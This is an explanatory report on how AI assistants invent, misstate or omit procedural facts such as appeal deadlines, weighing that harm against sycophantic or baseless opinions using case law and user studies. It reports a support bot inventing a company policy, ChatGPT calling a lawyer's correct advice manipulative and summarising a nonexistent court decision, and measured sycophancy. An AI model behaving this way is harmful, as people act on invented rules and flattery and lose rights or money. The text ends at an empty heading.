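# Hallucinated deadlines: the harm done by invented procedural facts in AI answers, and how to measure it

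## What procedural facts are and how an answer can get them wrong

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini when a form is due, which papers to send with it and how to contest a decision. Much of what the assistants say is correct, but some answers contain a deadline, limit or required document that no authority ever set, or that an authority has since changed. A common worry is that these errors do more harm than invented opinions, because people act on a date without checking it. Testing that worry requires a clear definition of these errors.

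In a well-documented case from mid-April 2025, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, began logging some customers out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from a bot, signed "Sam", that cited a rule Anysphere did not have. According to Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, the email presented "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

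The customer posted the reply on Reddit, where other customers took the rule to be real. One, who ran ten machines at once, did not want ten subscriptions and announced that they were cancelling that day. The original customer was leaving too. Three hours later, the company replied that people could use Cursor on several machines. A security update caused the logouts, eWeek reported, and the company later refunded affected users and began labeling AI-written support replies.

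The number of people who left is uncertain. Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025) describes a wave of cancellations, while eWeek mentions only threats to cancel. The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that some customers closed their accounts. None of the three gives a number, but in all of them customers read a rule, believed it and began deciding what to do with their money before anyone at the company had confirmed it.

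### Procedural facts

The one-device rule had the form of a procedural fact, which is a statement of what someone must do under a rule in force, including any deadline, numerical threshold, required document or office. Such a rule can be a statute, an agency's regulation or a company's own terms.

Procedural facts take five forms. A deadline is the last day an action counts, such as the last day to return shoes for a refund. A threshold is a figure at which a duty or entitlement begins or ends, like the income above which a person has to file a tax return. A step is something a person has to do, often in a set order, such as reporting a theft to the police before claiming on insurance. A document is a paper the process requires, like proof of address to open a bank account. A contact is the office, address or phone number a person needs to use, such as the consulate that replaces a lost passport.

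Most of these facts are arbitrary, so nobody could work them out from general knowledge. A refund period of 28 days is no more logical than one of 30. A wrong figure therefore looks as sensible as the right one, and a reader who does not know the rule has no reason to suspect it.

### How a language model produces an answer

Each assistant runs on a language model, a program with billions of numerical settings. In pretraining, developers fit those settings to an enormous body of text until the program can calculate, for any passage, how likely each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) is. Later, in post-training, they adjust the settings so that the output takes the form of useful replies. To answer a question, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

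A language model generates a date the same way it generates the words around it, without needing a table of deadlines. It will probably produce the correct date if its training text repeated that date many times, but it can still produce something that looks like a date if the text did not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show this with a small test in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

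Researchers call this hallucination. In this report, the word means a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. A later section covers why models produce such statements when they could say "I don't know".

People say an assistant answers from memory when it relies only on what it learned in training. Many assistants can also fetch documents. Software searches the web or a chosen collection and places the passages it finds alongside the user's question, and the model uses them to produce its answer. This is called retrieval grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) among engineers. It gives the model access to rules that changed after its training ended. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that this makes answers more accurate, but not 100% accurate. Errors remain partly because a model can misread a correct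 passage or fail to resolve a conflict between the passage and what it learned in training, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*.

### One question, four faulty answers

Suppose a carer in Leeds, England, has claimed Carer's Allowance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, has refused the claim in a letter dated 1 March. The carer asks an assistant, "How long do I have to appeal a benefit decision?"

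The correct answer has two stages. The government's guide, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, tells claimants to ask the DWP for a mandatory reconsideration, in which it looks at the decision again, normally within one month of the date on the letter. The DWP then issues a notice with the outcome. A claimant who still disagrees needs this notice to appeal to an independent tribunal, and usually has one month from the date on it to do so. The carer's first deadline is therefore 1 April.

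An assistant can go wrong here in at least four ways. The answers in this table are made up for illustration, and the last column applies if the carer uses all the time the answer allows.

| Fault | Faulty answer | What is wrong | Result for the carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | "You have ten weeks from the date of the letter. Enclose a certificate of dispute from your council." | The process has no ten-week limit and no such certificate. | The request goes in on 10 May, more than five weeks late. |
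| Outdated | "You have one month. Send your appeal to the DWP." | Appeals no longer go to the DWP, and a reconsideration has to come first. | The letter arrives on time but starts no appeal. |
| Misapplied | "You have 42 days to ask for a re-determination." | This is the Scottish rule, for a Scottish benefit. | The request goes in on 12 April, 11 days late. |
| Incomplete | "You have one month to appeal to the tribunal." | True of the second stage; the first is missing. | The tribunal cannot take the appeal, and the month for a reconsideration runs out. |

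Any of the four errors can leave the carer without a valid challenge on 2 April. The carer might not lose the challenge altogether, because DWP staff might treat a misdirected appeal as a request for reconsideration, and time limits can sometimes be extended. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) notes in its guide to another benefit, Universal Credit, that the tribunal may extend the one-month limit for an appeal to as much as 13 months for a good reason. But the carer would then have to persuade an official or a judge to consider the challenge, whereas a correct answer would have left them with a right to be heard. The errors do much the same damage, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

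The ten weeks and the certificate are an invented procedural fact, which no past or present rule contains. The model lacked the information, and the calculation filled the gap. Abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know, would have prevented the error but would not have told the carer the date. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *HalluLens* that abstention stops made-up content without adding knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply what is missing.

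An outdated procedural fact was once correct, but a new rule has replaced it. The DWP's statistics release, *Mandatory Reconsiderations, requests and decisions to October 2014, Great Britain*, describes the former process, in which claimants lodged appeals with the department. The process changed for Carer's Allowance on 28 October 2013. A model learns the old route from any text written before that date, and retrieval helps only if the search returns a current page. Old pages often stay online. One DWP page still uses the future tense for what the department will do "towards the end of October 2013". A staff leaflet on the same reform, *What to do when a claimant wants to appeal*, remains on a government server under a notice that it is no longer current. If software copies the leaflet without the notice, the copy no longer shows that the leaflet is out of date.

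The 42-day deadline is a misapplied procedural fact, meaning a real rule stated for the wrong place, person or situation. The carer could find the figure on an official website, since mygov.scot's *How to challenge a decision* gives 42 days for Carer Support Payment, the Scottish counterpart of Carer's Allowance, and 31 days for most other Scottish benefits. The deadline can also change for the same person. When someone moves from Personal Independence Payment, a DWP disability benefit, to Scotland's Adult Disability Payment, the time for a first challenge goes from one month to 42 days, according to mygov.scot's *Challenging a decision about your Adult Disability Payment*. Rules vary within England too. Citizens Advice's *Appealing against a benefit decision* mentions different rules for Housing Benefit and cases in which people on Employment and Support Allowance can skip the reconsideration.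 Because the carer's question named neither a country nor a benefit, knowing more rules would not have been enough. The assistant needed to ask which benefit and where, or at least to state which case its answer covered.

An incomplete answer is the hardest to catch because everything in it is true. A checker who compares it sentence by sentence with the government's guide will confirm both the month and the tribunal. The checker can spot the omission only by comparing the answer with a list of what a full answer must contain, and someone has to write that list for each procedure.

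Experimental evidence supports separating gaps in what a model has learned from mistakes it has learned. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models multiple-choice questions and varied only the form of the prompt, for example by shuffling the order of the options. They counted the questions on which at least two versions of the prompt led to different answers. For GPT-NeoX-20B, that share was 52% on Med-HALT, a medical test, and 23% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Accuracy was poor on both, at 29% and 20%. Many of the medical errors were therefore close to random, while the misconceptions tended to stay the same across prompts.

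These models are small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants, but the practical consequence probably still applies. If the carer rewords the question and asks again, an invented deadline may well change, which is a warning that it could be wrong. An outdated deadline, learned from thousands of old pages, is likely to stay the same, and the repetition will look like confirmation.

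### Hallucination and plain error

Authors disagree about which of these faults to call hallucinations. Liu and colleagues describe how the word's meaning has changed. In early work on machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. As people began asking models open questions with no source document, the word came to mean fluent but factually wrong text in much of the literature.

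That broad usage is still common. In *HalluScore*, a test of 827 questions in Arabic, Alansari and Luqman (2026) define hallucination as output not grounded in verified facts or reliable sources, and they list outdated training data among its causes. They also record "partial hallucination", where a reply answers the main question correctly but adds something fabricated. An answer that gave the correct one-month limit but added the imaginary council certificate would be an example. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) also counts outdated knowledge as a cause of hallucination, along with gaps in knowledge and failures of reasoning.

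Bang and colleagues define hallucination much more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it is given. They treat truth about the world separately and call it factuality. In their example, a model whose training ended in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris games, which Summer Olympics was the latest. It answers Tokyo, which is wrong but matches what the model learned, so they don't count it as a hallucination. By the same reasoning, the carer's outdated answer would be a failure of factuality only.

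The distinction helps a developer decide whether to retrain a model or connect it to a search engine. It is hard for an outside evaluator to apply, because they would have to know what was in the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which also separates hallucination from factuality, acknowledges that the contents of the training data have generally not been established for the usual question-and-answer tests.

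Liu and colleagues propose a definition that makes the choice explicit. An evaluator first specifies a reference world *W*, which settles what counts as true, and a view *V*, the part of *W* that the model can see. A conflict policy *P* then determines which source wins when two disagree. The evaluator breaks the answer *y* to a question *x* into its separate claims, the set *C(y)*, and labels each one true, false or unknown. The answer hallucinates if and only if at least one claim *c* in *C(y)* is false under *W* and *P*:

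∃ *c* ∈ *C(y)* such that *T*<sub>*W,P*</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false

For the carer, *W* would be the benefit rules in force in England on the day of the question, and *P* would rank a current official page above an older page and above the model's memory. The invented and outdated answers each contain a claim that is false in that world. The misapplied answer does too, because it says "you" and 42 days is wrong for this carer, though right for someone else. The incomplete answer contains no false claim, so on this definition it is an error but not a hallucination. Sources disagree on this point too. *HAD* (2025), which sets out a detailed classification for software that detects hallucinations, counts omitting key details as a hallucination when it leads to facts being presented incorrectly.

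The broad usage suits procedural facts best, with *W* defined as the rules that apply to the person asking on the day they ask. The carer can't see the training data and has no reason to care whether a rule that doesn't apply came from an old web page or was made up. Invented procedural facts, such as Sam's one-device rule, therefore count as hallucinations below, and so do outdated and misapplied ones. An incomplete answer counts as a plain error unless what it does state is false.

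## Why a false deadline may do more harm than a false opinion

The carer in Leeds might also ask an assistant whether the refusal is worth challenging. If the assistant replies "you have a strong case" without any details of the case, it has made something up, just as it would by inventing a ten-week limit. The common worry is that the invented limit does more damage. The argument for this has four premises:

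1. A procedural fact settles what its reader does next, while an opinion leaves the reader a judgement to make.
2. People check procedural facts less than the stakes warrant.
3. The loss from acting on a false one is often large and final, and people often notice it only when they can no longer repair it.
4. People discount opinions, or weigh them against other opinions, before they act.

If all four hold, an invented procedural fact does more expected harm than a fabricated opinion. Expected harm is the average loss across everyone who receives the false statement, and it is the product of four quantities:

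expected harm = *b* × *a* × *u* × *L*

Here *b* is the chance that a reader believes the statement without checking it, *a* is the chance that a reader who believes it acts on it, *u* is the chance that nobody notices the mistake in time to fix it, and *L* is the loss that follows. Premise 1 implies that *a* is higher for procedural facts than for opinions. Premises 2 and 4 imply the same for *b*, and premise 3 implies it for *u* and *L*.

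Because the quantities are multiplied, the conclusion can hold even if one premise is false. If people believed opinions twice as readily as deadlines, a false deadline would still do more harm as long as the product of the other three quantities was more than twice as large for the deadline. The formula gives the harm per false statement, so if assistants produced a hundred baseless opinions for every invented deadline, the opinions could easily do more harm in total.

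Later sections cover how often people check dates and the harm a missed deadline does. Premises 1 and 4 depend first on what an opinion is and how people respond to one.

### Actionability and the two senses of fabricated opinion

Actionability is the degree to which a statement determines what its reader does next, without further judgement. One way to gauge it is to imagine a hundred people in the same situation who all believe the statement and want the same result. If they would all do the same thing, the statement is fully actionable. The more their actions would differ, or the more of them would stop to find out more, the less actionable it is.

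A hundred carers who wanted the allowance and believed they had until 10 May to challenge a refusal would all treat 10 May as the last safe day. Among a hundred who believed that the DWP often gets these decisions wrong, some would challenge the refusal, some would ring an adviser and some would let it go.

This definition assumes that the reader believes the statement, so it keeps actionability separate from credibility. A deadline in an anonymous forum post is as actionable as the same deadline in an official letter, though fewer people would believe it. Actionability also depends on the reader's situation, because someone whose claim succeeded has no use for an appeal deadline. Readers rely on a statement, meaning they act as if it were true, only when they believe it and it points to an action.

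The term "fabricated opinion" covers baseless judgements, such as "you have a strong case" from a model that has no details of the case. It also covers false attributions, in which the model credits a person or body with a view they do not hold. For example, an assistant might wrongly tell the carer that Citizens Advice recommends going straight to the tribunal.

A false attribution is a factual error, because the carer could look up what Citizens Advice recommends. It also gives the view the organisation's authority, so readers may trust it more than an unattributed judgement. If the organisation makes or interprets rules, as a court or tax office does, a view falsely attributed to it amounts to an invented rule. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for baseless judgements.

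### How courts separate facts from opinions

Courts have faced a similar problem for well over a century. The law of misrepresentation determines when someone who acted on a false statement can cancel a contract or claim compensation, and it generally protects people who relied on a statement of fact more readily than people who relied on an opinion. In *Peterson v. Auvel*, the Oregon Supreme Court (1976) set out the usual elements of a claim for deceit. The false statement ordinarily has to be one of fact, and the reliance on it must have been justified.

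In *Bisset v Wilkinson*, the best-known case on opinions, Robert Bisset sold New Zealand farmland to two buyers after telling them it could carry 2,000 sheep. They struggled to make a living from it and tried to cancel the purchase. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, found for Bisset. It held that a mistaken opinion gives a buyer no right to cancel "unless fraud is established", even if the opinion persuaded the buyer to sign (quoted in *Privy Council Case*, Otago Daily Times, 1926).

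Although two thousand is a precise figure that could easily pass for a fact, the judges treated it as an opinion because of what each side knew. Both knew that Bisset had never farmed sheep on the land as a single unit, and apparently nobody else had either. One buyer had no farming experience, but the other had been in charge of sheep on his father's large farm, and his father advised him during the negotiations. The buyers were in almost as good a position as Bisset to estimate the number of sheep.

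The judges also limited the rule. They noted that an opinion can contain a statement of fact, and that whether the speaker really holds the opinion is a question of fact. Calling a claim an opinion would not necessarily protect a speaker if no reasonable person with the same knowledge could have held that opinion.

An opinion can count as a misrepresentation of fact when the side giving it knows much more than the other. In *Smith v Land and House Property* (1884), the seller of a hotel had advertised it as let to "a most desirable tenant". The tenant was behind with the rent and went bankrupt shortly before the sale was due to go through. Whether a tenant is desirable is a matter of opinion, but the English Court of Appeal held that the seller had misrepresented the facts. Estates Gazette, reporting a later case, gives the principle that when the two sides do not know the facts equally well,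 an opinion from the better-informed side very often implies that they know facts to support it.

Expertise has a similar effect. Esso told Philip Mardon, who was about to take on a petrol station in Southport, that it would probably sell 200,000 gallons a year. The estimate ignored a planning decision that had ruled out direct access from the main street, and the business lost money. The Court of Appeal ruled in Mardon's favour in 1976, treating a forecast from a company with expert knowledge of the trade as closer to a statement of fact than the same forecast from an amateur.

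American courts also start from the position that people should not rely on opinions. In *Vogt v. Carriage Hills Golf Club* (1988), a woman said she "assumed" someone had checked a problem. The Minnesota court held that nobody would be justified in relying on that statement without some expression of certainty.

The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, contains the main exceptions, under which a false opinion can be grounds for a claim. According to the American Law Institute's *State supreme courts adopt Torts 2d provisions*, an Oregon court pointed to several of them. Section 539 covers opinions that imply supporting facts, and section 543 covers opinions from someone who seems to have no stake in the matter. The court quoted section 545, under which a layperson may be justified in relying on an agent's statement of the law. Section 545 matters here because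 most official deadlines are rules of law.

*McNabb v. Thomas* (1951), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., comes closest to the idea of actionability. The court accepted that an opinion becomes, in effect, a statement of fact if the speaker intends the listener to act on it, and contrasted this with an opinion offered as "a mere element to be investigated before action".

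A more recent decision, the US Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc., et al. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), concerned the statements that companies file before selling securities. Robbins Geller's *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers' liability for misleading statements*, a law firm's summary, explains that investors cannot sue merely because an opinion turned out to be wrong, but may have a claim if the company did not believe the opinion or had no reasonable basis for it. A baseless judgement from an AI assistant fails the second test by definition.

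Someone who consults an AI assistant is usually more like the hotel buyer than the sheep farmers. They know less about the procedure than the assistant appears to, the answer often gives no sign of doubt, and they are asking because they need to act. The courts' reasoning suggests that relying on an opinion here is almost as reasonable as relying on a fact. This weakens premise 1, but only partly, because courts decide which reliance deserves protection, and their decisions are poor evidence of how people actually behave.

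### Four borderline statements

A statement can be an opinion and still be highly actionable, or a fact and barely actionable at all.

An assistant that says "It is too late to appeal" has already applied a deadline to the reader's case. Everyone who believes the statement responds in the same way, by not appealing. It therefore counts as a procedural fact, although it sounds like a judgement. It is harder to check than a date because it contains no figure to compare with an official page. It can also be false after the normal limit has passed, since tribunals accept some late appeals.

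"You have a strong case" is a judgement. A reader who believes it still has to decide whether the likely gain justifies the money and effort of a challenge. Nearly everyone who believes it will go ahead if a challenge is free and requires only one form to be filled in, but many will not if it means paying a lawyer for two years. The statement also implies that the speaker has seen some supporting facts, as the hotel seller's description of the tenant did.

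"Most people file in spring" is a factual claim that a reader could check against statistics. It gives readers little to act on, because it sets no date and requires nothing. The risk comes from what they infer. Someone in Britain who inferred that spring was early enough to file an online tax return would miss the 31 January deadline.

"You do not need a lawyer for this" can mean that the rules let people represent themselves, which is a procedural fact, or that this person would manage well alone, which is a judgement. The rules may allow self-representation even when the person would manage badly, but someone who believes the statement on either reading goes without a lawyer.

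Brown (2026), in *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure*, describes a study of more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases. The share of non-prisoner cases brought without a lawyer rose from an average of 11% to nearly 17% in 2025, and the researchers concluded that AI had contributed. The increase is not itself evidence of harm, because some of those people might otherwise have had no way to bring a valid claim.

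Premise 1 is therefore only generally true. Procedural facts are nearly always highly actionable. Opinions vary widely in how actionable they are, and a few, such as advice to do without a lawyer, determine what someone does as firmly as a date does.

### Evidence that people act on AI opinions

A bigger problem for Premise 4 is that people do not seem to discount what AI systems argue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with either an AI or a human who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

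The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Of the people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. In the last of the four experiments, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

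These systems had instructions to persuade, but in ordinary use the more likely problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the person asking in 51% of cases taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong.

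Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of an AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25% more certain that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, neither effect differed significantly between people who were told a reply came from an AI and people who thought it came from a person. This suggests that people do not discount a judgement because an AI produced it.

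Cheng and colleagues also point out that this kind of affirmation is hard to check against any outside truth. There is no reference page for whether someone was right to stop speaking to their sister, whereas the carer can compare a deadline with a government page, even if people check dates too rarely.

Sycophancy can mislead people without any false statement at all. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with a simple model. A person has seen some evidence *d*<sub>0</sub> and settles on a hypothesis *h*\*. An unbiased assistant would supply the next example, *d*<sub>1</sub>, from the world as it is. A sycophantic one supplies an example that fits *h*\*. The person does not know this and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

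*p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>, *d*<sub>1</sub>) ∝ *p*(*d*<sub>1</sub> | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>)

Now suppose many people do this, each starting from a hypothesis drawn in proportion to how plausible the first evidence makes it. Taken together, the examples they receive match what the first evidence already led them to expect. On average, therefore, their beliefs do not move:

E[*p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>, *d*<sub>1</sub>)] = *p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>)

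The group gets no closer to the truth, but each person keeps seeing examples that fit their own hypothesis and becomes surer of it.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. An AI gave them further examples over three rounds. Of those who got random examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot. For another group, the researchers told the AI to give examples that fitted both the participant's guess and the real rule. Every example was meant to be true, but only 8.4% of this group found the rule.

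The result is only suggestive. A planned comparison showed no significant difference between examples that confirmed the guess and examples that contradicted it (8.4% versus 14.1%). The large gap between random examples and the ordinary chatbot came from an exploratory analysis, and the whole task took about five minutes.

Premise 4 also assumes that people have other opinions to weigh against an AI's. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of several AIs or used none. People usually prefer to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who had a sycophantic AI than among those who had a neutral one. The effect is small, but it suggests that agreeable AI advice may gradually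 replace some of the advice that would have corrected it.

Finally, opinions can lead to losses as large and permanent as those from a missed deadline. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The court has only his allegation so far, and medical advice usually mixes facts with judgements, but an answer such as "this can wait" can be dangerous even if it contains no invented rule.

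### The Nippon Life suit

An Illinois lawsuit may show an AI's opinion overriding a correct answer about procedure. Nippon Life, the American subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 4 March 2026. The account below is based on its complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), and OpenAI denies liability.

Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon Life over disability benefits and settled in January 2024. She accepted a payment, gave up all further claims and agreed to have the case dismissed with prejudice, which means permanently. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen it. He reminded her that she had signed a release and explained that the case could not be reopened.

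Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT called the reply dismissive and emotionally manipulative. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a request to reopen the case. The court refused on 13 February 2025, because second thoughts about a settlement were not a valid reason. She had already started another lawsuit, to which she later added Nippon Life. By the time Nippon Life filed its complaint, she had filed 44 motions and similar requests in that lawsuit. Nippon Life puts its costs at about $300,000 and is also seeking $10 million in punitive damages.

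If this account is right, Dela Torre had the correct procedural answer in writing from a professional, and a baseless judgement about his motives outweighed it. That judgement was also easy to act on, since a client who believes their lawyer is manipulating them has an obvious reason to dismiss them. Her motion relied on a real rule, Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets federal courts reopen a final judgment on limited grounds. ChatGPT's mistake was to judge that her circumstances might meet those grounds.

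The complaint does describe one apparent fabrication. A filing in the second lawsuit cited a 2013 decision, *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, with a volume and page number, for a point about arbitration. Nippon Life states that no decision exists with that title and citation, yet ChatGPT summarized it when asked. This would be a false attribution of a ruling to a court. It probably caused little of the $300,000 loss, which seems to have come mostly from the number of filings.

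OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. Brown quotes its argument that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts words and is "incapable of practicing law". Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, sees a contradiction, because OpenAI also tells the court that ChatGPT improves access to justice for people without lawyers. Nippon Life replies that a company is responsible for its tools, whatever those tools can know or intend. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. A ruling on the motion would decide whether the claims can go ahead, but would not establish whether Dela Torre would have acted differently without ChatGPT.

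### Replies to the objections

The best evidence for the defence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which separates being influenced from being harmed. In the study, 1,500 people made a series of decisions drawn from 30 types, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to forecast share prices. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then some discussed the decision with an AI while others decided without one.

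The AI in Conlon and Schwardmann's study was clearly sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people who had started on opposite sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study had expected the conversations to push people further the way they were already leaning. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI much more sycophantic, most of the benefit disappeared, but people still did not end up significantly further apart than those who had no AI.

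This is probably because even a flattering answer contains useful information that the person had not considered. Cheng and colleagues could not have detected this benefit, because they compared two kinds of AI reply and had no group that decided without one. Nothing similar offsets the harm of an invented deadline, because the rest of the answer would not reveal the right date to a reader who believes it.

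This reply supports the argument's conclusion but undermines premise 4. The participants followed the AI's advice rather than discounting it, and on average it helped them. The result may also not carry over to someone like Dela Torre, who had a long-standing grievance and used ChatGPT for months. The experiment's tasks were short and clearly described, and participants had to answer questions about each one correctly before starting it.

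Another reply is that much of AI's persuasive power comes from the facts it states. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its advantage over debaters given extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. They conclude that AI wins by supplying more information more quickly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), also supports this reply. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of their claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

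If that is how AI changes minds, some of the harm critics attribute to opinions comes from false facts. But the evidence is mixed. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation, though their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. And most of the facts in a political argument are statistics and examples, which are much harder to act on than a deadline.

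In the Nippon Life case, Dela Torre wanted to reopen the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT, so its answer reinforced a decision she was already close to making. She also had several chances to reconsider, since her lawyer had warned her and the court rejected her motion within weeks. Someone who follows an invented ten-week limit gets no warning until it has expired. *u* is usually lower for an opinion, because other people tend to challenge a plan based on a bad judgement before it is complete. But people do not always correct a mistake they notice, and by Nippon Life's account Dela Torre kept filing for months after the court rejected her motion.

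People often accept an AI's opinions, so premise 4 needs rewriting. A more defensible version is that acting on a bad opinion usually takes longer and gives people more chances to object, and that the surrounding advice is often useful enough to offset some of the damage. This version still supports the conclusion for a typical error, but it doesn't cover cases such as "this can wait", where an opinion leads straight to an irreversible loss.

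None of these studies compares the two harms directly. Batista and Griffiths come closest because they contrast sycophancy with hallucination, but they tested only sycophancy. To compare the harms directly, researchers could give people the same realistic task, such as contesting a refused benefit, and randomly assign them an answer with either an invented deadline or a baseless judgement. Participants could check whatever they liked, and the researchers would record what each person did and lost. The existing experiments measure shifts in attitude, willingness to apologise and success at a guessing game, which cannot be converted into missed appeals or lost income.

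## Whether people check dates and figures before acting on them

Premise 2 of the argument is that people check procedural facts less than the stakes warrant. It concerns *b* in the formula for expected harm, the chance that a reader believes a false statement without checking it. A reader can check a deadline by opening a link in the answer, searching separately, ringing the office or asking someone who knows. Most of the evidence on behaviour is about clicks, because researchers can record them easily but can hardly record phone calls at all.

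### What people do after reading an AI answer

Since 2024, Google has placed an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many results pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. On pages with a summary, they clicked on one of its sources in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on a result in 15% of visits. They were more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary (26% versus 16%).

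In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used the same data to test whether the difference in clicks arises because the questions that trigger a summary need fewer clicks. The difference remained after they controlled for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits, but observational data cannot show that the summaries caused it.

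In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 people in the US install a browser extension for two weeks early in 2026, and hid Google's AI summaries from a randomly chosen group of them. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people who could not see it made 0.61 clicks on ordinary results per search, while those who could see it made 0.38, or 38% fewer. (Their later article in ProMarket puts the drop at 39.8%.) Hiding the summaries made no difference to how easy people found it to get information.

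People follow links from chatbots less often than from search engines. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reconstructed 409,133 ChatGPT sessions on US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Only 5.4% of sessions led to a recorded visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Nearly three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to an outside website from it in those ten months.

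People can check an answer without clicking a link. If the carer in Leeds read an answer and then typed in the address of the government's website, Shi and colleagues' method would not connect the visit to the answer. Many sessions also give people nothing to look up, for example when they ask for help making a letter more polite. The rate was higher when the household was also browsing sites for software developers (13.6%) or academic research (12.9%), so people may follow links more when their task depends on a source.

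These studies show that people rarely open a source after reading an AI answer. None of them separates questions about deadlines from questions about film casts or recipes, so they can't show how often people open a source when a benefit or a tax penalty depends on the answer.

### What people say they do

Survey data show how many people could be exposed to a false deadline. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of 5,119 US adults used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* reports that 60% in the same survey said they read AI summaries in search results, with adults aged 65 and over the least likely to do so.

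The consumer group Which? surveyed 4,189 adults in Britain in September 2025. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that about half of those who used AI trusted its information to a great or reasonable degree, as did two thirds of frequent users. Just over a tenth of AI users said they always or often relied on it for legal advice, and about a sixth said the same for financial advice.

These answers measure use and trust, not checking. Someone can trust an assistant to a reasonable extent and still confirm a date before posting a form. People may also misreport how much they check.

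Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded what people reported and what they did. The 192 participants were US graduates who did not work in medicine. They each answered eight difficult medical questions and were shown a prepared AI answer to each, four of which were wrong. They could open links in the AI answer or use a Google search panel beside it.

One group saw the AI's answers with no indication of the AI's uncertainty. These participants reported using an internet search on 48% of the questions the AI got right and 57% of those it got wrong, but the software recorded a search on only about 34%. Reported and recorded use of the links were much closer, both at roughly half. Some participants may have searched in another window or counted opening a link as a search, but the gap is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people whether they check answers.

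### Whether sources and signs of doubt help

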